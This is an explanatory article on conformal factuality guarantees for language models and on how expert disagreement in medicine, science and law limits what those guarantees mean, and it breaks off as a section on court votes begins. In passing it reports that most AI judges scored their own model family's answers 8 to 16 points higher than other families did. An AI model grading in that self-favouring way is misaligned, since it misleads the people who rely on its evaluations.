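# What a factuality guarantee means when experts disagree on the truth

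## What a factuality guarantee promises and how agreement is measured

A factuality guarantee is a proved lower bound on how often an AI system's output is correct, as judged by a stated labelling procedure. A typical guarantee is that at least 90% of answers contain no false claim. Such guarantees matter most for large language models, which write fluent text whether or not the content is true. Statisticians obtain these bounds through conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples to set a threshold so that outputs are correct according to the labels at a chosen rate, whatever the model. In medicine, law and science, those labels come directly or indirectly from experts, who often disagree.

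*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) includes an answer from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, to the question of how often a shingles vaccine is required. The answer contains three claims: doctors typically recommend the vaccine for adults aged 50 and older, it comes in two doses two to six months apart, and people should receive it once in their lifetime. Suppose that five doctors check each claim. All five accept the first two. Three accept the third, because a healthy adult who has completed the course needs no repeat. The other two reject it, because a patient who had an older shingles vaccine may also need the newer one, and would not get it if they followed the "once in their lifetime" advice.

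With conformal methods, "90% factual" means that, over a long run of similar questions, at least 90% of answers will show the user only claims labelled "true". It doesn't measure the share of claims in this answer that are true, which is 100% according to three of the doctors and 67% according to the other two, or the share of doctors who accept the whole answer, which is 60%. Deciding whether this answer counts as a success requires a single label for the shingles claim, on which the doctors disagree. A hospital that takes the majority vote will record a success, while one that asks whichever doctor is on duty will record a failure two times in five. The success rate, which statisticians call coverage, is "voted coverage" under the first policy and "aggregated coverage" under the second, where the label is drawn at random from the distribution of expert answers.

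### Split conformal prediction

The standard method, split conformal prediction, is easiest to follow on multiple-choice questions because they have only a few possible answers. Suppose a hospital has a model that gives a probability to each of four options. The hospital also has a calibration set of 99 questions with known answers, none of which were used to train the model. For each new question, it wants a shortlist that includes the correct option at least 90% of the time. The error level, α, is the failure rate the hospital is willing to accept, in this case 10%.

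The first step is to give every calibration question a score, a number that grows as the correct answer fits the model's prediction less well. One common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A confident success then scores near 0 and a confident mistake near 1. The hospital sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes as its threshold the score in position

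⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where n is the number of calibration questions and the brackets mean "round up". With n = 99 and α = 0.1 this gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Say that score is 0.80. For a new question the hospital lists every option that would score 0.80 or less, which means every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives the four options 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the shortlist contains the first two.

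The proof that the shortlist works assumes only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 99 calibration examples and the new one doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption. Under it, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) puts it in an informal proof, the new example has no special status among the rest. If there are no ties, the score of the new example's correct answer is therefore equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. If it is among the 90 smallest scores, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it is below the 90th smallest calibration score and the shortlist includes the correct answer. Otherwise, the shortlist misses it. Coverage is therefore exactly 90%.

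For other values of n and α, coverage is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1), where the "+ 1" counts the new example. Because of the rounding up, coverage is never less than 1 − α, and without ties it never exceeds 1 − α by more than 1/(n + 1). With 50 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 46th smallest score and coverage is 46/51, or 90.2%. Taking the 45th because 45 is 90% of 50 would give only 88.2%. Very small calibration sets give nothing useful. With eight questions and α = 0.1, the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so it is set to infinity and the shortlist includes every option. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that coverage holds trivially in this case.

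The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces high scores, a high threshold and long shortlists. But the 90% is an average over questions and over possible calibration sets, which statisticians call a marginal guarantee. One topic can therefore do much worse than another.

### From shortlists to filtered text

A shortlist doesn't help much with free text, because nobody can list every paragraph a model might write about shingles, and a patient wants one answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, get around this by using entailment. One statement entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. For example, if a reference work gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace as Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky, it entails that Lincoln came from Kentucky, but not that he came from Idaho. They count an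 answer as correct when the reference entails it.

Each answer has a set of all the statements that entail it. The answer is correct exactly when this set contains the reference, so checking whether a text is true becomes a matter of checking set membership, and the ranking argument applies. Vaguer answers have larger sets because more statements entail them. Deleting a claim from a paragraph therefore enlarges its set, as adding an option does in the multiple-choice case. No one has to write out the sets.

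The algorithm, conformal factuality, runs as follows.

1. The language model answers every question in the calibration set, and a further prompt splits each answer into claims small enough to check one at a time.
2. A scoring function gives each claim a confidence score. In frequency scoring, the version that did best, the model answers the same question five more times, and the score reflects how often those answers support the claim.
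3. An annotator compares each claim with the reference and records a yes if the reference entails it, a no if it does not.
4. For each calibration question, the algorithm finds the lowest cut-off above which no claim with a "no" survives.
5. It sorts these cut-offs and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.
6. For a new question, it deletes every claim that scores below this cut-off, and a last prompt merges the remaining claims into prose.

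If a calibration answer has four claims that score 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the annotator rejects only the one that scores 3, the cut-off for that answer lies just above 3. The method keeps the claims that score 5 and 4, but removes the true claim that scores 1 along with the error. Only the highest-scoring error in an answer affects its cut-off, which makes the method simple but rather wasteful.

The theorem requires that the calibration questions and the new question be exchangeable, and that the strictest cut-off leave an empty answer, which every reference trivially entails. Under these conditions, the probability that the reference entails the filtered answer is at least 1 − α. The proof repeats the ranking argument with cut-offs in place of scores. The new question has its own cut-off, which the user doesn't know, and it is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 cut-offs. If the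 final merging step neither adds nor drops a claim, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, around the turn of 2024. They took 50 prompts from each of three sources: requests for short biographies, real Google queries, and competition mathematics problems. Without filtering, between 25% and 30% of GPT-4's biographies were free of errors. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. On the Google queries, filtering raised correctness by about 15 percentage points, from the high seventies, and removed a quarter of the claims. Correctness in mathematics rose by about the same amount, with only a tenth of the claims removed. The filtered answers read like cautious versions of the originals. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy loses his date and place of birth and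 several supposed award nominations, but keeps his career at *The Globe and Mail*. In a problem that asks for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, the filter deletes GPT-4's incorrect evaluation of the middle term, so the reader has to work out that term.

To check the guarantee, they split each set of 50 answers into two halves 1,000 times, fitting the cut-off on one half and measuring correctness on the other. Average correctness closely followed the target, but individual splits varied around it with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Some of that scatter must come from testing on only 25 answers. Still, a user who labels 25 answers once and keeps the resulting cut-off for a year depends on that single calibration, rather than on the average over many.

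These figures are now out of date, and most later work has tried to delete less. At a 90% level, the original method removes nearly all of the shingles answer. Cherian and colleagues let the level vary with the question, and keep almost the whole answer with a guarantee of 63%. They also learn a better scoring function, which raised the average share of claims kept on medical questions from 24% to 39% at a fixed 90% level. Their method also extends the guarantee to chosen groups of questions. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines confidence scores from several language models, and replaces the single most confident error with a running product of scores over all the claims. On medical questions at a 90% level, this method kept 50% of claims, compared with 31% for the method of Cherian and colleagues and 2% for the original.

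Other variants change what is guaranteed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) deals with chains of reasoning, where a step may make no sense once the filter has removed the step before it. Its method builds a graph of which claims depend on which and uses it when filtering. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for questions about images, bounds the expected share of false claims among those kept. An answer with one false claim among ten is a failure under the original guarantee, but under this one it has a 10% error rate, which a user who set α at 0.1 has agreed to accept on average.

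Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, point out that an empty answer still counts as factual, so a system can score highly while saying very little. When they calibrated filters for smaller open models on the labelled GPT-4 claims from the 2024 experiments, correctness fell below the target, most of all in mathematics, because claims from one model are not exchangeable with claims from another.

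### The correctness test is an assumption

Experts enter the procedure only at step 3, and the algorithm treats the annotator's yes or no as fact. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge in a footnote that entailment can be ambiguous. They write that their guarantee holds for any definition of it, provided that the test always returns a yes or a no. Domain experts, crowd workers or an automated fact checker can apply the test. The only logical property they need is that the empty answer passes.

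So the theorem holds whether the annotator is careful or careless. Even if the annotator tossed a coin to label each claim, the filter would delete almost every claim, and the few left would match the coin tosses at the promised rate. The theorem bounds the rate of agreement with a labelling procedure, and the user has to decide on other grounds whether that agreement amounts to truth.

Labelling procedures vary considerably across the published experiments. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in earlier crowd-sourced labels and labelled the claims themselves, using Google as a check. They sorted claims into four classes, Factual, Subjective, Unverifiable and False, and counted the first two as correct. Counting subjective claims as correct is defensible for biographies, where a phrase like "a prominent opponent of Soviet policy" is partly opinion, but in medicine it would mark as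 correct much of what doctors disagree about.

Medical experiments have mostly involved doctors only indirectly. Cherian and colleagues used a benchmark of about 4,850 questions, each paired with a reference answer written by either a person or a language model. Only 201 of the questions have what the benchmark's creators call gold-standard physician responses. GPT-3.5-Turbo then labelled each claim according to whether the reference answer supported it. A 90% guarantee calibrated on these labels means that, in at least 90% of filtered answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo would label no claim as unsupported by the reference. Automated labelling is now usual. Chen and colleagues used gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and compared a sample of its labels with human ones. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language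 Models*, used GPT-4o. They also separate, more clearly than most, the score that ranks claims by uncertainty from the function that decides whether a claim is correct. Improving the score lets more claims through under the same guarantee, whereas changing the correctness function changes what is guaranteed.

Binary labels can also hide disagreements caused by a claim's wording. In one example from Noh and colleagues, an answer compares the antidepressant amitriptyline with the sedative alprazolam. The data set marks as false the answer's claims that amitriptyline "is not used for anxiety disorders" and that confusion "is not a typical side effect" of the two drugs. A doctor who takes "used for" to mean "licensed for", or who reserves "typical" for the most common effects, might well mark one or both as true.

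Such a change can make the filter stricter for every future question, including those on which all doctors agree. With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, for example, the filter uses the 90th smallest cut-off. Suppose five of the answers contain a confident claim on which doctors split, like the one about shingles. If the annotator accepts those claims, the five answers have low cut-offs. If the annotator rejects them, all five move to the top of the ordering, and the filter uses the cut-off that used to be 95th.

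Suppose that a filter reaches 90% coverage by one panel's labels, but that in 8% of answers it keeps at least one claim that this panel accepts and a second panel rejects. By the second panel's labels, coverage may be as low as 82%. Anyone relying on the guarantee therefore needs to know how much a second panel would disagree with the first.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. For a larger panel, the usual version averages this share over all pairs of raters. Five doctors make ten pairs. When they split three to two in favor of the shingles claim, three pairs agree that it is true and one pair agrees that it is false. Pairwise agreement is therefore 40%, even though 60% of the doctors back the claim.

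Percent agreement takes no account of luck. Two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this with the formula

κ = (pₒ − p꜀) / (1 − p꜀),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and p꜀ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it can be negative.

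Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, work through a veterinary case. Two specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog was fit to breed.

| | Examiner 2: yes | Examiner 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner 1: yes | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Examiner 1: no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 7 | 60 |

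The examiners agreed on 52 + 1 = 53 dogs, so pₒ is 53/60, or 0.883. Chance agreement is the product of their rates of "yes" plus the product of their rates of "no": (58/60 × 53/60) + (2/60 × 7/60) = 0.858. Kappa is then (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or 0.18. One widely used scale calls this "slight" agreement, though Kowalska and colleagues warn that the boundaries of all such scales are somewhat arbitrary.

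Krippendorff's alpha, devised by the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between raters and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all their labels were pooled and reassigned at random. (It is unrelated to the error level α.) It works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can count small differences on a graded scale as less serious than large ones, so it suits expert panels in which not everyone labels every item. In the table, Dₒ is 7/60, or 0.117. The 120 pooled labels comprise 111 yeses and 9 noes, so two labels drawn from the pool differ with probability 2 × 111 × 9 / (120 × 119) = 0.140, which is Dₑ. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.117/0.140, or about 0.17, close to kappa, which also corrects for chance agreement.

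The two specialists agreed on 88% of dogs but had a kappa of only 0.18 because both said "yes" to nearly every dog. Two raters who do that will agree 86% of the time by chance. That leaves little room for agreement above chance, and the seven disagreements use up most of it. When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the table to 27 joint yeses and 26 joint noes but kept the seven disagreements, percent agreement stayed at 88% and kappa rose to 0.77. Statisticians call this the prevalence effect, or the kappa paradox. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes it as a problem for all kappa-like statistics, including those for larger panels.

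The same pattern appears when physicians review AI systems. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) asked two physicians whether a language model's labels for health queries were reasonable. Both said yes on 92% to 95% of queries, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. The study also compared labels from two language models, which agreed 92.8% of the time on whether a query needed clarification, with a kappa of 0.17, and 92.3% of the time on whom the query was about, with a kappa of 0.89.

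Rajkomar and colleagues treat the physicians' low kappa as an artefact that conceals genuine consensus. They are partly right, because the physicians did endorse nearly everything, and skewed labels make kappa sensitive to a handful of disagreements. But a low kappa still reflects real disagreement about the rare category. If one rater objects to four labels in 64 and the other objects to none, percent agreement is 94% but kappa is exactly zero, which is a fair measure of how well the two can pick out the same bad labels. Kappa can also be high when labels are skewed. For the dogs' right eyes, the labels were nearly as skewed, with the examiners passing almost nine in ten, but both examiners failed six of the seven eyes that either failed, and kappa was 0.91.

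The rare category usually matters most for a factuality guarantee. Most claims in a competent model's answer are true, but the filter's cut-off depends entirely on the claims that annotators mark as false. Two doctors could agree on nine claims in ten but hardly ever reject the same one, and their labels would then produce quite different filters. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each label. The left-eye data illustrate the need for this, with 94% agreement on "yes" and 22% on "no".

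Agreement studies usually count single judgements, but a conformal guarantee covers whole answers, so the two rates cannot be compared directly. If two doctors agreed on 88% of claims, and their disagreements fell at random, they would agree on every claim in a five-claim answer only 53% of the time. Real disputes probably cluster on a few contentious claims, which would make the true figure higher, but agreement on whole answers will usually still be lower than agreement on single claims.

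## How far doctors disagree

Two doctors who label the same medical material usually agree on between two thirds and nine tenths of it. They agree on most clear cases and split on borderline ones, so the rate of agreement depends heavily on how many borderline cases the material contains. It also depends on whether they are reading an image, interviewing a patient, marking an AI system's answer or checking a single claim.

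### Diagnosis from images

Pathologists who read breast biopsies place each sample on a scale from harmless to invasive cancer. Atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer) and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, a cancer still confined to the milk ducts) fall in between. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues tested how consistently 115 practising pathologists from eight US states applied these categories. Each pathologist read 60 slides from a pool of 240 cases, which gave 6,900 readings. Three internationally known specialists had read all 240 cases separately and then settled their differences in meetings. The pathologists matched the specialists' agreed diagnosis in 75.3% of readings.

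| Agreed diagnosis | Cases | Pathologists who matched it | Read it as more severe | Read it as less severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 72 | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 72 | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 73 | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 23 | 96% | – | 4% |

In one case, 27 pathologists read the same atypia slide. Nine called it benign, 13 called it atypia and five called it DCIS. Labeling the slide by the most common answer would make it "atypia", even though fewer than half of the pathologists chose that diagnosis.

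Halasey's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* describes how pathologists reacted when the result seemed to imply that nearly a quarter of their readings might be wrong. They had reason to object, because the participants saw only one slide per case and could not order further stains or ask a colleague, as they would at work. The researchers also deliberately chose many hard cases. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but makes up only 4% to 10% of real biopsies, while invasive cancer made up 10% of the test cases and makes up nearly a quarter of real biopsies. If pathologists kept the same success rate for each diagnosis, they would match the specialists on roughly 83% to 88% of biopsies in an ordinary mix.

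Calling a diagnosis that differs from the panel's an "error" is also questionable. All three specialists agreed on only 75% of cases at first reading. For atypia, 80% of their first readings matched the diagnosis they later settled on. Elmore and colleagues add that they have no evidence that the specialists' diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do.

Experience made a modest difference. Pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week matched the panel 72% of the time, and those who read 20 or more matched it 80% of the time. Their own doubts were a better guide to whether they would match the panel. They did so in 82% of the readings where they wanted no second opinion and 63% of the readings where they wanted one. Someone collecting labels can therefore learn a good deal about which items are in dispute by asking each expert how sure they are.

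Even very experienced specialists disagree on hard images. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years in the field, to diagnose 270 magnified photographs of skin lesions. A group of neural networks had all classified 80 of the images correctly and all failed on the other 190. The dermatologists' agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.456 on the 80 images and 0.275 on the 190. Their agreement with the data set's labels fell from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.08. Poor image quality explains part of the drop, since the dermatologists struggled with 18 blurred or otherwise poor images. The way the researchers chose the images probably explains some more. Good networks will all appear to fail on a mislabelled image, so the 190 may well contain an unusual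 number of wrong labels.

### Psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists get their evidence by talking to patients, so two of them can disagree about what a patient reports as well as how to classify it. The field trials for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, measured both kinds of disagreement together. Clinicians at 11 academic centres interviewed patients in their usual way, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. A second clinician interviewed each patient separately four hours to two weeks later, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*.

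*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives usable kappas for 23 diagnoses. They were highest for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia (0.78), autism (0.69) and post-traumatic stress disorder (0.67). Schizophrenia reached 0.46, major depression 0.28 and generalised anxiety 0.20. For a proposed new diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression in adults, kappa was almost exactly zero.

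These kappas are easier to interpret as probabilities. If two clinicians diagnose a condition at the same rate p, the chance that the second repeats the first's diagnosis is p + κ(1 − p). At the Houston centre, clinicians diagnosed major depression in 36% of patients, with a kappa of 0.25. If one clinician diagnosed a patient with depression, there was therefore a 52% chance that the other would too. The two would have agreed on about 65% of all patients, including those neither diagnosed with depression. For post-traumatic stress disorder at the same centre, the chance of a repeat diagnosis was 82% and overall agreement was about 85%.

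The researchers attribute much of the disagreement about depression and anxiety to patients who meet the criteria for several disorders at once. One clinician may diagnose post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another who heard the same story decides that post-traumatic stress explains all the symptoms. They agree on post-traumatic stress but disagree on the other three diagnoses.

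Agreement also varied between hospitals. For mild neurocognitive disorder, kappa was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at UCLA, so an agreement figure from one hospital may not predict agreement at another. Some of the disagreement must come from the patients, who may feel better after two weeks or mention something new the second time. Experts who label the same written transcript don't face that problem, so they would probably agree more often than these clinicians did.

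### Judging AI answers

Marking an AI system's answers right or wrong is the task most like calibrating a factuality guarantee. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five language models answer the same fill-in-the-blank questions from a flashcard collection that German medical students use. Ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained where they lacked the expertise. They could see the flashcard's own answer as a guide, but they worked alone and had no joint training.

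All ten physicians rated the same 200 questions. On average, each pair of physicians agreed on 84.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.612 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.598. They agreed much less on how difficult the questions were, with an alpha of 0.208. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, agreement rose to 88.3% and kappa to 0.709.

Agreement was highest, at 89%, for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose answers the panel mostly marked wrong. It was lowest, at 80%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate of the five models. This may be because bad answers often contain a mistake that any doctor would notice, while better ones leave more room for disagreement, such as over whether they are complete enough. If so, agreement figures from weak models may overstate how much doctors would agree on answers from the much stronger models now in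 use.

Physicians also abstained more often as questions got harder, with the typical rate rising from 2.7% for the easiest group to 13.7% for the hardest. Conformal factuality needs a yes or a no for every claim, so anyone calibrating on such labels has to decide in advance how to treat an abstention.

For another 3,600 questions, two physicians rated each set of answers. The tenth physician voted on the 2,770 of 18,000 answers (15%) where those two had not produced a majority. After the extra votes, only 2% of all the answers in the benchmark lacked a label, so the final labels alone show almost no sign of dispute.

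Philipp and colleagues tested AI judges on the same task. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched the panel's majority on 87.8% of answers, about as often as a single physician did. But it never abstained, even on the hardest questions. Four of the five models scored their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than models from other families did. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies of such judges and found that their agreement with experts varied substantially between tasks. A good AI judge can therefore serve as an additional doctor on some tasks, but it doesn't resolve the doctors' disagreements.

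### Checking single claims

Doctors can disagree even when an answer is split into small claims and they have a source to check them against. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), two medical doctors compared 129 single facts from AI-written conclusions about health questions with a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of the evidence on a clinical question. They labelled each fact "supported", "not supported" or "contradicted", and agreed on 69.1% of the facts, with a kappa of 0.519.

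The doctors also did the reverse, checking whether an AI-written conclusion supported each of 119 facts from the reviews' own conclusions. They agreed on 83.2%, with a kappa of 0.658. Agreement may have been higher because this task had only two labels and a much shorter text to search. A filter that keeps only supported claims would remove a fact whether it was unsupported or contradicted, so the earlier 69.1% may understate the agreement relevant to such a filter. A third doctor settled the disagreements, though Jung and colleagues acknowledge that some can reflect legitimate differences in background and expertise.

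The doctors spent about six minutes on each fact. At that pace, one doctor would need 99 hours to check a calibration set of 99 answers with ten claims each, and a panel of five would need almost 500 hours in total.

In a larger study, *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had three clinicians from a pool of 25 check each of 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays against the patient's own hospital record. Agreement was 88.5% for single claims from AI-written summaries and 66.6% for whole sentences written by human doctors. These doctors wrote in fragments and included plans and questions, and about a fifth of their sentences made no checkable statement. They had also drawn on conversations and notes missing from the record.

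Agreement fell to between 31% and 34% on statements that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", whoever had written the summary. The figure is partly low by construction, because this group excludes every statement that all three clinicians supported. When three raters split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, or 33%, so averages this close to 33% suggest that clinicians rarely rejected a statement unanimously. Rejected claims determine a conformal filter's cut-off, so the labels that most influence the filter are also the least reproducible.

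### Whether one verdict is the right measure

In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) doubt that experts can give a health claim a single verdict. Their five clinical experts judged claims from Reddit, such as that pineapple juice helps with sinus inflammation. For each claim, the experts read the original post and the same ten abstracts of randomised trials, then chose either "no relevant abstracts" or one of five labels ranging from "refutes" to "supports". During each round they met to discuss their disagreements and refine the guidelines. In the final round of five claims, agreement (kappa) was still only 0.124 for verdicts based on the abstracts and −0.184 for verdicts based on the experts' own clinical knowledge.

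Joseph and colleagues argue that the task lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Many claims had no trial that could test them, sometimes because one would be unethical or impractical. Others were too vague. One person with ADHD wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", which some experts took to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others took to mean skipping periods. The experts also thought the post wrongly assumed that the menstrual cycle was weakening the writer's medication, but they disagreed about whether this should count against the claim.

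Experts still disagreed when they understood a claim the same way. If the person recommending pineapple juice expects relief within days, the claim is false, but one expert might call it a small inaccuracy and another a harmful one. In discussion, experts often accepted each other's explanations but still preferred different labels. Joseph and colleagues conclude that a fact-checking system should ask users what they mean and explain the evidence, as a doctor would with a patient, rather than aim for a single label.

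The argument is stronger than the numbers behind it. Twenty of the 25 final verdicts were "no relevant abstracts", and the experts were unanimous on three of the five claims. These counts alone imply that pairs of experts agreed at least 68% of the time, so the low kappa is partly another case of the prevalence effect. All the disagreement came from the other two claims. An automatic search had chosen the abstracts, so some verdicts may reflect a poor search rather than a lack of evidence. Joseph and colleagues warn against generalising too far from these results.

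Reddit posts are also unusually vague. The claims in the Cochrane and hospital-record studies were more self-contained, and doctors agreed on them more often. The examples show that some disputes come from the wording of a claim or the choice of labels, and more medical knowledge would not resolve these. They don't show how common such disputes are. Task designers can prevent some of them with little effort by specifying in each claim whom it applies to and over what period, and by giving "no evidence" a separate label from "false".

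### A coin-toss model of expert accuracy

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to calculate expected accuracy from agreement among experts. If a share p of experts backs the majority label on a question, another expert from the same population will give that label with probability p. Over many such questions, that expert's expected accuracy against the majority label is therefore p, however skilled they are.

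If the majority label counts as correct, the new expert resembles the old ones, and answers to different questions are independent, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. When p, the chance of answering each question correctly, is 0.6, an expert has a 98% chance of scoring at least 50 out of 100, but only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring at least 80. When p is 0.9, the chance of scoring at least 80 is 99%. An exam full of disputed questions therefore makes good doctors look like poor ones, and at p = 0.5 nobody could tell their scores from guessing.

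Elangovan and colleagues tested the model with CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had labelled 500 of the X-rays for the presence or absence of various findings, and three others had read the same images. The three matched the majority label 95% of the time on average when the five were unanimous, and 63% of the time when the five split three to two, close to the predicted 60%. The table shows results for three of the findings, with the number of X-rays in brackets.

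| Finding | Three-two split | Four-one split | Unanimous | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted accuracy | 60% | 80% | 100% | – |
| Enlarged heart | 66% (142) | 79% (196) | 98% (162) | 81% |
| Lung opacity | 62% (106) | 83% (125) | 96% (269) | 86% |
| Support devices | 67% (50) | 90% (105) | 98% (345) | 93% |

The predictions fit well, but on support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the new radiologists did clearly better than predicted when the vote split four to one. Five votes also give only a rough estimate of what radiologists in general would say. On some X-rays where all five agreed, someone on a larger panel would have disagreed.

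The table helps explain why weak AI systems can appear to match experts. On support devices, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trailed the radiologists by 26 percentage points where the labels were unanimous, but by only seven where they split three to two. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for each level of agreement. They also point out that when two doctors disagree, an adjudicator adds only one more opinion, so the result is a two-to-one vote, with p at about 0.67, even if the data set records it as settled.

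The model also implies that an expert's rare labels contradict the majority more often than their common ones. Suppose the majority regards 10% of claims as false, and an expert has a 90% chance of agreeing with the majority on each claim. Out of 1,000 claims, the expert will on average mark as false 90 of the 100 that the majority considers false, but also 90 of the 900 that it considers true. Half of the expert's "false" labels will then contradict the majority.

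### The ceiling on single answers

The same reasoning limits what any AI system can achieve. Suppose experts split among several answers to a question, and a system must give one. If a randomly chosen expert judges the system's answer against their own, the chance of a match equals the share of experts who chose that answer. The system therefore does best by choosing the most popular answer. Over many questions, it cannot expect to match a randomly chosen expert more often than the average share of experts who chose the most popular answer.

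For enlarged hearts in the CheXpert data, this average is (142 × 0.6 + 196 × 0.8 + 162 × 1) / 500, or 80.8%. Even a system that always gave the majority label would match a random member of the labelling panel on only 81% of X-rays. More training data or a better model would not raise this limit. A hospital therefore cannot get 90% aggregated coverage from single yes-or-no answers.

Voted coverage has no such ceiling, because a system can in principle predict every vote. Elangovan and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that expected accuracy on three-two splits is 60% for both people and machines. That is true of a system that behaves like one more expert, but a system that learns which answer most experts favor can do better. They discuss earlier work by Richie and colleagues, in which models reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 67% on material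 where humans reached 57%, but say that chance could produce such a gap.

Small panels limit voted coverage in practice, because their votes depend partly on who happens to be on the panel. If 60% of all radiologists favor an answer, a panel of five will vote for it only 68% of the time. A system that always gave the answer most radiologists favor would still be marked wrong on almost a third of such questions.

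Small panels also make the ceiling on aggregated coverage look higher than it is. With five votes on a yes-or-no question, one side always gets at least 60%. Even when the profession is evenly split, the larger side of a five-person panel gets 69% of the votes on average.

Many studies publish only the agreement between pairs of experts, but for yes-or-no labels this is enough to estimate the ceiling. If a share p of experts gives the majority answer, two random experts agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never more than p. So if average pairwise agreement is A, the ceiling is between A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. For the German physicians, A was 84.1%, which puts the ceiling between 84% and 91%. The majority of nine physicians matched the tenth 88.3% of the time, which narrows the range to about 88% to 91%. A system that marks these answers right or wrong therefore cannot be guaranteed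 to match a randomly chosen physician 95% of the time.

A system can exceed the ceiling by giving more than one answer. For enlarged hearts, a prediction set may contain both "present" and "absent", which matches every radiologist's label. On an X-ray where the radiologists split three to two, listing both raises the chance of a match from 60% to 100%. To raise the overall rate from 80.8% to 90%, a system would have to list both on at least 115 of the 500 X-rays, even if it could identify exactly which ones the radiologists dispute. On those 115, a doctor would learn nothing from the set about whether the heart is enlarged.

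A claim filter gets past the ceiling by removing claims from an answer. Suppose an answer includes the claim that people need the shingles vaccine once in their lifetime. A randomly chosen member of the panel of five then has a 60% chance of accepting the whole answer. Deleting the claim leaves an answer that all five accept, but the patient no longer learns whether they will need the vaccine again.

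## How far experts in law, science and current affairs disagree

Agreement among lawyers varies even more than agreement among doctors. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights vote unanimously on 93% of alleged violations. But five law students agreed little more than they would have by chance on whether simplified insurance clauses kept their legal meaning. In science, many apparent disputes disappear once someone corrects a faulty question. Fact-checkers agree less about whether news claims are true than about whether answers are politically neutral.

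### Votes at the European Court of Human Rights

Many courts publish how their judges voted, which provides an unusual record of expert disagreement. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Cases that follow well-established case law go to a committee of three judges. Others may go to a Chamber of seven, which decides by majority, or to a Grand Chamber of 17. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected the votes from about 11,000 cases.

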